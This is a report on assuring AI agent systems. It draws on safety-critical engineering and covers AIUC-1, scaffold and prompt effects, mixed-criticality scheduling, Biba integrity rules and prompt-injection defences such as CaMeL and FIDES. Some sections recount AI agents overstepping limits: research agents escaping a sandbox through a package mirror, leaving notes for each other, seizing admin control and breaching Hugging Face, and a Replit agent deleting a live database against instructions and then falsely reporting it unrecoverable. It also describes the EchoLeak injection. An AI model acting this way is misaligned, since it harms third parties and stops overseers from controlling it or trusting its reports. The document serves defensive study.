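In 2025, a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. Unlike the developers' frameworks, it applies to companies that build agents on other people's models. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists the 49 requirements of the January 2026 version, which range from data privacy to plans for handling failures. The startup revised the standard in April and July 2026, so a buyer should check the details below against the current text.

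| Check | Status before the revisions |
| --- | --- |
| Test the system, assess the problems found and get a named person's approval before deployment | Mandatory |
| Have outside experts test the agent's tool calls every three months | Mandatory |
| Have outside experts test for hallucinations (made-up or false output) every three months | Mandatory for agents that produce text or speech |
| Build the AI tests into the normal software release process | Optional |
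| Scan models and software libraries for vulnerabilities before deployment | Optional |

The tool-call requirement is stricter than anything in the developers' frameworks, since four times a year someone outside the company must review how an agent uses its tools. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, the assessors look for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's scope. Their report must cover the method, the findings and a timetable for fixing problems. The requirement does not set a failure rate above which the agent must stop operating.

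In the tool-call test, the assessor checks how the model uses a tool, and someone else has to check the tool itself. The dosing agent can pass the test and still harm the patient if it makes a permitted call to the drug database and gets back a wrong limit.

*Conduct pre-deployment testing*, from myctrl.tools, has a different gap. It applies to system changes that require formal review or approval, so if a company's procedures treat an edit to the system prompt as routine, the edit may never trigger a test. In the hospital, such an edit could make the scaffold skip the dose-limit checker. A company can close the gap by requiring review for any change to a component at the top level, however small it looks.

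Vulnerability scans are optional, although the two malicious LiteLLM versions reached users as an ordinary software library. A mandatory scan might not have stopped them, because scanners mostly look for flaws that someone has already reported. None of the 49 requirements in LatticeFlow's list deals specifically with test environments or research infrastructure. The closest ones cover the model's deployment environment, third-party access, and checks on model suppliers.

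AIUC-1 is a new standard, and *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says the weight of a certificate will depend on the standard's structure, its governance and whether the market accepts it. For a safety case, the assessor's report is more useful than the certificate because it gives the method and findings. The report can support a claim that outsiders tested how an agent uses its tools, on a certain date and by a certain method, but not a claim that every component reached the level of assurance it needed.

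### OpenAI's comparison of scaffolds

The best available evidence that a scaffold can change a model's behaviour comes from an investigation into a July 2026 accident. OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then built an evaluation of how readily a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task, and ran it with different scaffolds and system prompts.

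In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI says its models' propensity to attack infrastructure can drop more than 100-fold with the production ChatGPT scaffold and system prompt. It says the production scaffold and prompt for Codex, its coding agent, can also reduce the propensity to less than one per cent of its level with the lighter, generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI calls the Codex experiments preliminary. It does not say which models it tested, how many runs it made or what the baseline rate of attacks was.

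Without the missing starting rate, readers can't tell how often an agent would still attack outside systems after a 100-fold reduction. The reduction would leave one attack in 1,000 runs if the agent started at one in ten, but one in a million if it started at one in 10,000. The number of runs matters too, because a team would need about 3,000 runs without a single attack to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. And because OpenAI says "can drop", the figure may describe the best result and not the typical one.

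The comparison also changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so the improvement might come almost entirely from a few sentences telling the model to stay within bounds, or from limits in the scaffold on what the model can do. The difference matters because a model can ignore an instruction but cannot use a tool that the scaffold doesn't offer. A team that wants to rely on the improvement should test all four combinations of old and new scaffold with old and new prompt.

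Even with these gaps, an effect of this size is hard to dismiss. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had larger reasoning budgets, and it gave some of them far larger budgets than its products allow. So a figure for how often a model misbehaves applies to that model in a particular configuration, meaning its scaffold, prompt, tools, permissions, reasoning budget and active safeguards. Testers should record all of these with the result.

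Anthropic already sells one underlying model in two configurations, Fable and Mythos (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A test of how often Fable blocks dangerous biology requests would therefore provide little evidence about Mythos.

If the hospital rents a model and writes its own scaffold, it cannot cite OpenAI's 100-fold reduction for its own system. It has to test the combination it will use. If it tells a regulator that its agent rarely exceeds its authority, and the evidence comes from tests with a certain system prompt, that prompt is part of the safety argument. The prompt then needs the same assurance level as the claim, and the hospital has to repeat the tests when the prompt changes. Many teams let anyone on the project edit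 the prompt, which would be unusual for a level D component.

### Research without production safeguards

OpenAI's production systems have several safeguards that its research systems often lack. Classifiers block dangerous cybersecurity requests before they reach the model. System prompts include instructions to stay within bounds. In Codex, an optional feature called auto-review has a second model examine any action that needs extra permissions, and then block it or ask the user. The tests that led to the Hugging Face incident ran without these safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later applied auto-review to records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

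There are good reasons to run research this way. A capability test with the classifiers switched on would largely measure the classifiers. If they blocked all 898 ExploitGym tasks, the model would score zero, and OpenAI would learn nothing about what someone who stole the model could do with it or how strong the safeguards need to be. Laboratories also train many model versions that they will never release, and full release testing for each one would be expensive and would slow the work, including safety work. Some research also requires actions that a strict environment would block, such as downloading software packages.

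The case against a lower standard for internal models starts from the rule that criticality depends on possible harm, which doesn't depend on whether a model has customers. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Research models are also often a company's most capable and least tested. Removing the prompt, the classifiers and the reviewing model leaves the test environment as the only safeguard. An environment that was adequate as one safeguard among four may be far too weak by itself, so it needs a higher assurance level.

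OpenAI's checks on research systems were weaker in practice too. The company monitors models by reading their chain of thought, the text in which they reason before acting, but it had focused this monitoring on internal coding rather than research workloads. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its most capable models. Staff are expected to pause the work if they receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. This resembles a release gate for research, because the run continues only if someone can justify it. OpenAI also plans to test whether models it uses only internally are aligned, meaning that they act as their developers intend. It has publicly committed to these changes, but it will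 take time to see how well they work.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers how the company reviews models before internal deployment, monitors internal use, isolates training and evaluation runs, and reviews code changes. Anthropic claims that these measures are likely to mitigate several kinds of catastrophic harm from internal use. Outsiders can challenge this claim because the report is published. Under a change Anthropic made in April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from its management, can also request an external review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers.

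The commitments on internal tools are less firm than those on products. For the automated research threshold, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that developers across the industry account for internal tools that are less restricted than their products, but Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan at that threshold includes keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for problems.

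Developers can keep some production safeguards on during capability tests. A classifier that blocks requests changes what a test measures, but a monitor that only raises an alarm does not, so there is little reason to switch the monitor off. An instruction to leave other people's systems alone might also be compatible with a fair test of hacking skill. OpenAI could check this by comparing ExploitGym scores with and without its production prompt. If the scores stay about the same while attacks on outside systems fall 100-fold, the research prompt should include that instruction too.

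## Keeping components of different levels apart

If a team cannot bring a weak component up to the required level, it has to stop that component's faults from reaching stronger ones. Engineers have worked on this problem for more than forty years, mostly inside single computers. AI developers need the same protection across networks of shared services, where connections are harder to see.

### Freedom from interference

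ISO 26262 bases freedom from interference on cascading failure, in which one element of a system fails and makes another fail. *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021), a paper from TASKING, which makes programming tools for car software, defines one element as free from interference from another when nothing that goes wrong in the second can make the first fail.

The property applies in one direction. In the hospital, no failure of the dashboard may affect the dose-limit checker, but the dashboard can go blank whenever the checker fails, because a blank dashboard hurts nobody. The definition also covers every possible failure. If the dashboard has run for a year without disturbing the checker, the hospital knows only that the failures of that year were harmless, and it still has to show what would stop other failures from affecting the checker.

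The standard divides interference into three types.

| Type | What can go wrong | Example in the dosing agent | Usual defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | One component overwrites another's data, or changes it halfway through a read | A bug in the document reader alters the limit that the checker has just loaded | Separate memory regions, enforced by hardware |
| Timing and execution | One component holds the processor, or a lock that another needs | A 900-page letter keeps the reader busy, and the checker never runs | Time limits, and a watchdog that notices missed deadlines |
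| Exchange of information | A message arrives late, twice, damaged or at the wrong place, or never arrives | The checker gets yesterday's kidney result again instead of today's | Counters, checksums and time limits on messages |

AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership that writes common software standards for cars, counts timing and execution separately and so has four groups. Its operating system places applications in separate memory regions and prevents code in one region from modifying another, but it doesn't protect components in the same region from each other. It also accepts "trusted" applications, which may run with the protections off and unrestricted access to memory. Marking an application as trusted therefore exposes every other component to its faults. An AI team creates much the same risk when it gives a service an administrator account to save time.

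AUTOSAR adds that the separating mechanisms are safety-related, so engineers must develop them accordingly. This follows from tracing hazards to components. If only memory protection keeps a faulty reader from interfering with the checker, a failure of that protection can lead to an overdose, so the protection needs level D, like the checker.

Components can also interfere by using up resources that others need. Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* mentions file handles, memory and locks. It also says that two components of the same level can interfere, so a team still needs the analysis even if everything on a machine is level D.

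Ordinary operating systems provide part of this protection. *Interference Scenarios for an ARM64 Linux System*, from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical products, explains that each program has its own map of memory. Programs cannot corrupt each other as long as the kernel, the core of the operating system, never assigns the same writable memory to two of them. Code inside the kernel is not separated in this way and can write to any kernel memory mapped as writable. A faulty device driver in the kernel could therefore disturb every program on the machine.

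This matters for AI agents because developers often run them in containers, which package a program with its files but share the host's kernel. The separation between two containers therefore depends on that kernel. Virtual machines each run their own kernel on top of a smaller layer called a hypervisor, so an agent that takes over its own kernel must still get past the hypervisor.

### Partitions and separation kernels

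Aircraft makers traditionally gave each critical function its own computer. ARINC 653, a specification first published in 1996, allows several functions to share one. Each application runs in a partition, with its own memory and its own slot in a fixed, repeating schedule. For example, a cycle of 100 milliseconds might give flight control 40, the displays 30 and a maintenance program 20, with 10 to spare. If the maintenance program enters an endless loop, it wastes only its own 20 milliseconds, and flight control still starts on time.

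Partitions must not share memory directly. They exchange data through ports, and the system's configuration fixes in advance which ports connect. Some ports hold only the latest message, which suits a reading such as airspeed, and others queue messages.

The computer scientist John Rushby had reached a similar design in 1981 while working on security. Developers were struggling to verify large security kernels meant to control everything users did. Rushby proposed a separation kernel, a small program that makes one computer behave like several separate machines joined by known lines. Its developer has to prove that information cannot flow between the machines except along those lines. The proof is manageable because the kernel's operation does not depend on what the programs in each machine do.

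The seL4 kernel is a well-known example of such proof, since its developers have comprehensively verified it by mathematical methods. *It's Time* (2016), which extends seL4 to mixed-criticality systems, says the operating system must isolate both memory and time with high assurance. Engineers can then assure the critical components without raising the less critical ones to the same level, as the highest-level rule would otherwise require.

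But a verified kernel does not make the whole system safe. The US National Security Agency published requirements for separation kernels in 2007 and withdrew them in 2011, saying that meeting them did not by itself give enough confidence in a larger system. A kernel enforces whatever configuration people give it. If an engineer opens a channel from the hospital's document reader to the medication record, the kernel will let the document reader's mistakes through to the record.

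Partitions are harder to keep apart on multicore chips. They take turns on a single core, but on a multicore chip they run at the same time and often share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Suppose the checker runs on one core and the document reader on another. When the reader processes a huge file, it fills the cache and pushes out the checker's data. The checker then has to fetch that data from slower memory and may miss its deadline, even though the reader never used the checker's memory or time slot.

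According to Rapita Systems, DO-178C and ARINC 653 were written with single-core processors in mind. Regulators have since issued guidance for multicore chips. One objective in the FAA's version requires a developer to identify the channels through which software on different cores could interfere, and then to verify its way of dealing with them. Green Hills Software, which makes operating systems for aircraft, quotes this objective. The FAA lists shared memory, shared cache, the connections on the chip and shared peripherals as possible sources of interference.

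A delay of a few milliseconds rarely matters to an AI agent. But two components of an AI system can have separate memory and processor time and still affect each other through something nobody had listed as shared.

### Vestal's scheduling model

Fixed time slots are safe but wasteful, because each slot has to cover the longest time its program might need. In *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (2007), Vestal, an engineer at Honeywell, looked for a way to reduce this waste. Vestal conjectured that the surer engineers have to be of a program's longest running time, the higher the figure they choose. For a minor function, they may use the longest time seen in ordinary tests, while for a critical one they design tests to force the slowest path, or they count processor instructions. The same program can therefore have several worst-case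 times, each with a different degree of confidence.

Suppose two tasks share a processor and each must finish once every 10 milliseconds. The high-criticality task takes at most 3 milliseconds in ordinary tests, but a stricter analysis can guarantee only that it takes at most 6. The low-criticality task has a budget of 5 milliseconds.

| Situation | High-criticality task | Low-criticality task | Load |
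| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal running | 3 ms | 5 ms | 80% |
| The high-criticality task needs its worst-case time | 6 ms | 5 ms | 110% |
| The same, after the scheduler drops the low-criticality task | 6 ms | none | 60% |

Under a conventional analysis, which uses the 6-millisecond figure throughout, the design fails and the manufacturer has to buy a faster processor. Vestal instead checks each task with figures as trustworthy as that task requires. The high-criticality task runs first and finishes within 6 milliseconds. The ordinary figures are good enough for the low-criticality task, which waits 3 milliseconds, runs for 5 and finishes after 8, so both tasks pass. If the high-criticality task takes 6 milliseconds, the other has only 4 left and may be late, which is acceptable at its lower level. The high-criticality task has to run first because it could otherwise finish after 11 milliseconds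 and miss its deadline.

Vestal's method never drops a task. Burns and Davis record that Sanjoy Baruah later proposed abandoning all low-criticality work as soon as any task exceeds its normal budget. His proposal gives the 60 per cent in the last row.

Vestal tried his methods on workloads from three real avionics systems. The methods let the same processors take on 11, 42 and 59 per cent more work than conventional analysis did. He had to construct some of the running times from data that engineers had collected for other purposes, so he calls the results suggestive rather than conclusive.

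The paper also explains that enforcing a time limit while software runs makes the limit trustworthy, even if the software is untrustworthy and might contain an endless loop. The limit is then as reliable as the timer that stops the program, however poor the program is. The same approach works for an agent's tool calls or spending. If the hospital only instructs its model in the prompt to make at most 20 tool calls, it can only estimate how often the model will comply. If a counter outside the model blocks the twenty-first call, the limit is as reliable as the counter.

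### The dispute over dropping low-criticality work

Dropping low-criticality tasks is sensible only if those tasks matter less. *Mixed Criticality Systems – A History of Misconceptions?* (Ernst and Di Natale, 2016) argues that industry and much of the research community pursue different objectives. Its main example, as Burns and Davis relate it, is a function with a low ASIL under ISO 26262 whose failure would still be severe. A scheduler that dropped this function to save one with a higher ASIL but milder consequences would make the outcome worse.

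Like IEC 61508, the standard lets developers build a high-criticality function from different components of lower criticality. Dropping one of these components removes the redundancy that justified their lower criticality.

Graydon and Bate found "criticality" used to mean integrity level, importance and confidence, and they suggest using separate words. Importance would mean the consequences of a task finishing late, and confidence would mean how sure engineers are of its running time. In their example, when a combat drone enters a dogfight, its vision becomes more important and its de-icing less important, but the evidence about how long either task takes does not change.

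Graydon and Bate also heard in confidence that some developers let high-level functions take input from low-level ones. Those developers design the high-level function to tolerate bad or missing input until the low-level one restarts. This design fails if the scheduler never restarts the low-level function, so Graydon and Bate ask researchers to specify when dropped tasks will resume.

Burns, who works in this field himself, and Davis reply that the objections to abandoning tasks are at least partly misplaced. They argue that a high-integrity system should stay in its normal mode for its whole life, and that the switch that drops tasks is a theoretical possibility that helps engineers prove that critical work will always meet its deadlines. Coping with a real overrun is a separate problem, which the system can handle without abandoning tasks by running low-criticality ones less often, giving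 them less time or moving them to another processor. It can also abandon them in order of importance, which its designers rank separately from criticality.

This is a good answer for the proof, which requires only a limit on how much low-criticality work can disturb the rest. It is weaker for systems that do switch modes in use, as Burns and Davis accept cars could. They also agree with the critics that criticality is not the same as importance and that developers cannot simply drop low-criticality functions.

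AI teams face the same choice when their servers are overloaded. The hospital might rate its log collector QM because the collector cannot change a dose. If the servers shut down QM services first, the logs will stop during the overload, when the agent is most likely to behave oddly and staff most need a record. The hospital should keep a list of what to shut down first, separate from its ratings.

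### What AI components share

An agent's components often run on different machines, so separating their memory and processor time does little to isolate them. They can still affect each other through the services they share. The table gives a practical check for each of the most common shared services.

| Shared resource | How a fault can spread | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials | Every component that can read a credential has all the access it grants, and the logs may not show which one used it | Revoke one component's credential in a trial, and confirm that only that component stops working |
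| Caches | One component stores a bad item under a trusted name, and others load it | Store a harmless marked item from the lower-level component, and confirm that no higher-level component accepts it |
| Package mirrors | The mirror passes on altered code, or makes outside connections for a component that has no internet access | From the lower-level component, try to add a file and to reach a test address outside, and confirm that both attempts fail |
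| File stores | Keys, notes or results from one run remain available to the next | Leave a dummy key behind after one run, and look for it from another |
| Networks | A component reaches a forbidden system by way of a permitted one | Map routes with two or more steps, and test each forbidden destination from every service the component can reach |
| Computing quotas | One component uses up capacity that another needs | Run the lower-level component at full load, and measure whether the higher-level ones still respond in time |

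Shared quotas are easy to overlook because they can stop a component without any fault occurring. If the dosing agent and a research project use the same account with a model provider, a researcher who summarises 10,000 old letters can exhaust the account's limit and stop the agent. Separate accounts would prevent this if the provider applies its limits per account.

These checks depend on a complete list of shared services. A team can start the list from network logs and permission records, which include connections missing from the design diagram.

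### OpenAI's package mirror

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face involved most of these shared resources. Many of OpenAI's research agents worked in containers without direct internet access but still needed to install software, so OpenAI provided package mirrors, including one that ran JFrog's Artifactory. Besides supplying packages, this mirror was meant to reduce the agents' direct contact with outside systems and make the service more reliable. By design, many workloads used the same credential for it.

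The mirror was therefore partly a security measure from the start. Agents could use it, and it could itself connect to the internet, so it was also part of the barrier around them. OpenAI gives the following dates for the main events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 8 | An agent that could not finish its task without the internet tried to get there through the mirror, and failed |
| May 12–13 | Agents began to leave notes for each other in the mirror |
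| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the mirror. Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Agents gained administrator control of the mirror |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity took the mirror down. Responders found that agents had controlled it, rebuilt it and removed the shared credential from new workloads |
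| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 19–20 | After another alert, OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and stopped the evaluation |

The agents were looking for solutions to their test tasks, which they guessed Hugging Face might host. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data.

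Agents inside OpenAI gained administrator control of part of the company's cloud infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

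### The mirror as a misclassified component

OpenAI does not grade its components by integrity level, and it has not said what standard it set for the mirror. The hazard is that a model under test reaches systems outside the test. A failure of the mirror could cause that by itself, so under the tracing method the mirror needed the same integrity level as the sandbox, the isolated environment that held the agents.

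OpenAI treated the mirror more like an ordinary software service. Workloads shared a credential, and agents could store files in the mirror as well as fetch them. In early July, responders fixed the faults they had found, and the evaluations were running again two days later. If staff had classified the mirror as part of the containment, the events of May 26 would have counted as a breach, six weeks before the agents got out again. The alert of June 27 would have been a reason to stop the evaluation, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face's production systems.

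OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board, or understand its significance, when they dealt with the July outage.

Removing the shared credential was sensible, but it could not prevent the second escape, because the agents used a different, previously unknown flaw. A higher assurance level would not necessarily have removed that flaw either. OpenAI bought the mirror from another company and could hardly have rebuilt it to the standard of flight software, but it could have separated the mirror more strictly from the internet. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to connect directly, and the agent got out through the mirror instead. Equally strict limits on the mirror's own connections would have left far fewer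 places the agents could reach.

The evaluations also ran without the production scaffold and prompts that OpenAI later found could make such attacks much rarer, so more depended on the mirror than would in a product. Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### OpenAI's changes

After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research container service. Its wider plan is to assume that any workload, service or machine may be compromised, and to try to stop the damage from spreading.

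High-risk model code must now run in virtual machines. Separate network controls apply to it at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster of machines. The plan also bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet through another service. Further controls are meant to prevent a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services so that none of them offers a less protected way around the barrier, which in effect gives services like the mirror the assurance level they should have had before.

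The plan also covers people's decisions. OpenAI is writing rules for which events staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify who can pause the work. Clear rules could have changed the decision on June 27, when the evaluation continued even though the alert had worked.

Much of this was still under way when OpenAI described it in August. Under the plan, some high-risk workloads may still use a service that supplies cached internet content. That service now sits between the agents and the internet, as the mirror did, so it needs the same assurance level as the sandbox.

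### Replit's deleted database

A simpler failure occurred at Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software for its users. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no more changes. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

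The agent had access to the production database while doing development work, and the only thing protecting the data was an instruction that the model could ignore. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

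With separate databases, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data. A team can check the separation in minutes by trying to connect to the production database with every credential available in the development environment. All the attempts should fail. The agent's false report about the backup is also a reason for the team to test recovery independently, rather than rely on reports from the component that caused the damage.

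### A test for boundary components

A boundary component is anything whose failure would let a lower-level component affect a higher-level one. Kernels, firewalls and login services usually qualify, and so did OpenAI's mirror. To test a boundary component, the team should assume that the lower-level component is trying to get through, as OpenAI's agents were. The boundary component must meet every requirement below.

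| Requirement | How to test it | OpenAI's mirror, May to July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has the level of the most critical component or claim it protects | Compare its evidence with what that level demands | OpenAI has not published a level |
| The lower-level component cannot change its code, settings or credentials | Attempt each change from the lower-level component's account | Agents gained administrator control |
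| It carries only the traffic that the design allows | Try to pass a note between two workloads, and to reach an address that is not on the list | Agents did both |
| Another, independent control still holds if it fails | Give testers full control of it, and see what they can reach | Agents who got through it reached the internet |
| Someone stops the lower-level work when it fails | Stage a breach without warning, and time the response | The evaluation continued after the June 27 alert |

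If a component fails any of these tests, the team cannot claim separation, and the highest-level rule applies to everything on both sides of the boundary until the team repairs it. The team should also repeat the tests whenever the surrounding system changes. OpenAI warns that seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap.

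## Handling low-integrity data that reaches a high-integrity decision

Components on opposite sides of a boundary still have to exchange data. The hospital's dosing agent needs the patient's weight from a letter, and even a perfect partition around the document reader won't stop a wrong weight from getting through. Data is only as trustworthy as its source, so a team has to track the level of the data as well as that of each component. Computer security has had rules for this since the 1970s, and researchers have recently adapted them to AI agents.

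### Biba's integrity model

In 1977, Kenneth Biba proposed rules to protect military computers from sabotage. Existing rules dealt with secrecy, which he showed to be a separate problem. For example, every program on a machine might be allowed to read a database of transport routes, but almost none should be able to change it, because a logistics program would depend on it in a national emergency.

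Biba gave every program and every file an integrity level. His strict policy has two main rules:

- No reading from below: a program may read only data at its own level or higher.
- No writing upward: a program may change only data at its own level or lower.

A third rule stops a program from calling a higher-level one to do the writing for it. If a program reads file A and writes file B, the rules mean that level(B) ≤ level(program) ≤ level(A). The level therefore never rises along any chain of programs and files. This holds only if people assigned the levels correctly.

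The strict policy puts a lot of useful data out of reach. In Biba's low-water-mark variant, a program may read anything, but it drops to the level of the lowest data it has read:

new level = min(current level, level of the data)

A level 3 program that reads a level 1 file becomes a level 1 program and can no longer change files at levels 2 and 3. Biba disliked how this worked in practice because a program could lose access to the files it needed to finish its job, and only a restart would restore its level.

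He also described a looser policy, in which programs can read anything and keep their integrity level but must check the data themselves. Most AI agents work like this today, with the model as the only check.

The strict and low-water-mark policies never let data move up a level, while the looser one lets it move up with only the program's own checks to stop bad data. Businesses need a reliable way to raise data because they do it all the time, such as when a bank acts on a cheque that a stranger filled in. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson published a model based on commercial bookkeeping, in which only certified procedures may change important data. Some of these procedures take unverified input and either turn it into verified data or reject it. Someone must first certify that the procedure does this correctly, and that person may not run it. The procedure needs the same integrity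 level as the data it produces, because any fault in it would put bad data where other programs rely on it.

### Why an agent sinks to the level of its worst input

A language model works from a single context, which holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, tool outputs and any documents the agent has retrieved. The scaffold can mark where each piece begins, but any piece can influence anything the model writes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the same cautious rule as the low-water mark, giving the model's output the lowest level of anything in its context.

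Suppose a housing association uses an agent to pay suppliers. Payments require integrity level 3, the association's ordinary records are level 2, and anything an outsider can write is level 1.

| Step | What enters the context | Its level | The agent's level afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The developer's instructions | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | A request from the accounts office | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | A purchase order | 2 | 2 |
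| 4 | An email from a supplier | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | The supplier's entry in the register of bank accounts | 3 | 1 |

After step 3, the agent can no longer make payments. After step 4, it can't even update a purchase order, and the trusted entry at step 5 doesn't help because a minimum never rises. Most useful tasks involve reading an email, a web page or a file from someone else, so an agent under this rule soon loses permission to do anything important. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a system that works this way and gives the example of an agent that reads from an untrusted website, then gets an error when it tries to write to the user's data.

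If the team ignores the rule and lets the agent keep level 3, a supplier's email can direct a payment, which is an example of prompt injection. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) say prompt injection occurs when a model treats text supplied as data as a reason to change its tool calls or what it passes to them. In Biba's terms, the agent reads from below and then writes upward. Prompt injection requires no bug in the ordinary sense, because the model is meant to follow instructions in text.

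An injection can make the agent call a tool unrelated to the task, such as one that searches a drive for private files. It can also change one value in a call that the task requires, so that the agent pays the wrong account. A list of permitted tools would stop the first attack but not the second.

A documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw that the company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that an outsider's email could make Copilot retrieve other internal data and include it in a request that the outsider could observe. The victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft has fixed it and knows of no attack on customers.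 An assistant normally accepts email from strangers and searches internal files. The failure was that text at the lowest integrity level could control what a component with access to confidential data did next.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from planning by using two models and an ordinary software interpreter. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, and a quarantined model with no access to tools processes untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, adds that the quarantined model returns its results in a fixed structure, such as a list of client names from an email.

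The plan is a short program that the interpreter runs. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and carries the tags along when the program combines values. Before every tool call, it runs a policy that checks the tags.

For the housing association, the plan might be to fetch the email, extract the order number, amount and bank account, look up the order and pay. A request in the invoice for a list of tenants cannot add a step, because the privileged model never reads the invoice. It might cause the quarantined model to return a false account number, but that number would be tagged as coming from the email, and the payment policy can block it.

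Untrusted data can still affect which of the plan's existing steps are run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to groups of agents, calls this branch steering. If the plan is to pay urgent invoices today and queue the rest, any supplier can get paid today by writing "urgent" on its invoice. Plans must also be fairly simple. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL limits them to a subset of Python in which programs cannot define their own functions.

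Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) environments, along with attacks hidden in the data. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on it. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59.

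Other papers report better results for CaMeL. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67 per cent, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls its task performance comparable. The low figure comes from a competitor that had to adapt CaMeL's code, which may have lowered its score. But Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, also found that CaMeL gave the best protection of ten defences and lost the most tasks on four of the five models tested. The loss in task performance appears to be large, and it varies enough between set-ups that a team should measure it on its own tasks.

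### FIDES: a label on every value

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model decide its next step after seeing each result, as ordinary agents do. Every message, tool result and stored value carries two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When data from two sources is combined, as in a summary of two reports, only people on both lists may read the result.

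When a tool returns something that would lower the level of the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model then has three options:

- It can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
- It can have an isolated model answer a question about the contents. The answer goes into a new variable, which is also untrusted.
- It can open the variable, in which case its whole context drops to the level of what it reads.

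Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows a consequential action only if it is labeled trusted, and another allows data to go only to people who may read it. A policy can also set different requirements for different parts of a call. For a chat message, it might require a trusted recipient but accept text from a web page.

FIDES can also restrict an isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight options carries three, which is too little to hold an attacker's instructions. A policy may therefore accept such an answer from an untrusted document. That is reasonable for "Does this email propose a meeting?" but not for "Has the manager approved this payment?", where a false "yes" could release an unapproved payment.

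Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The middle columns give the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
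| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

In the second row, the low-water mark checks cut the ordinary agent's average task completion across the four environments from 84 per cent to 42 per cent. FIDES with checks completes 50 per cent, so hiding untrusted data recovers some of the loss, but an agent with no protection still completes far more. Hiding data is not enough by itself, since 21 attacks in the third row succeeded when nothing checked the labels.

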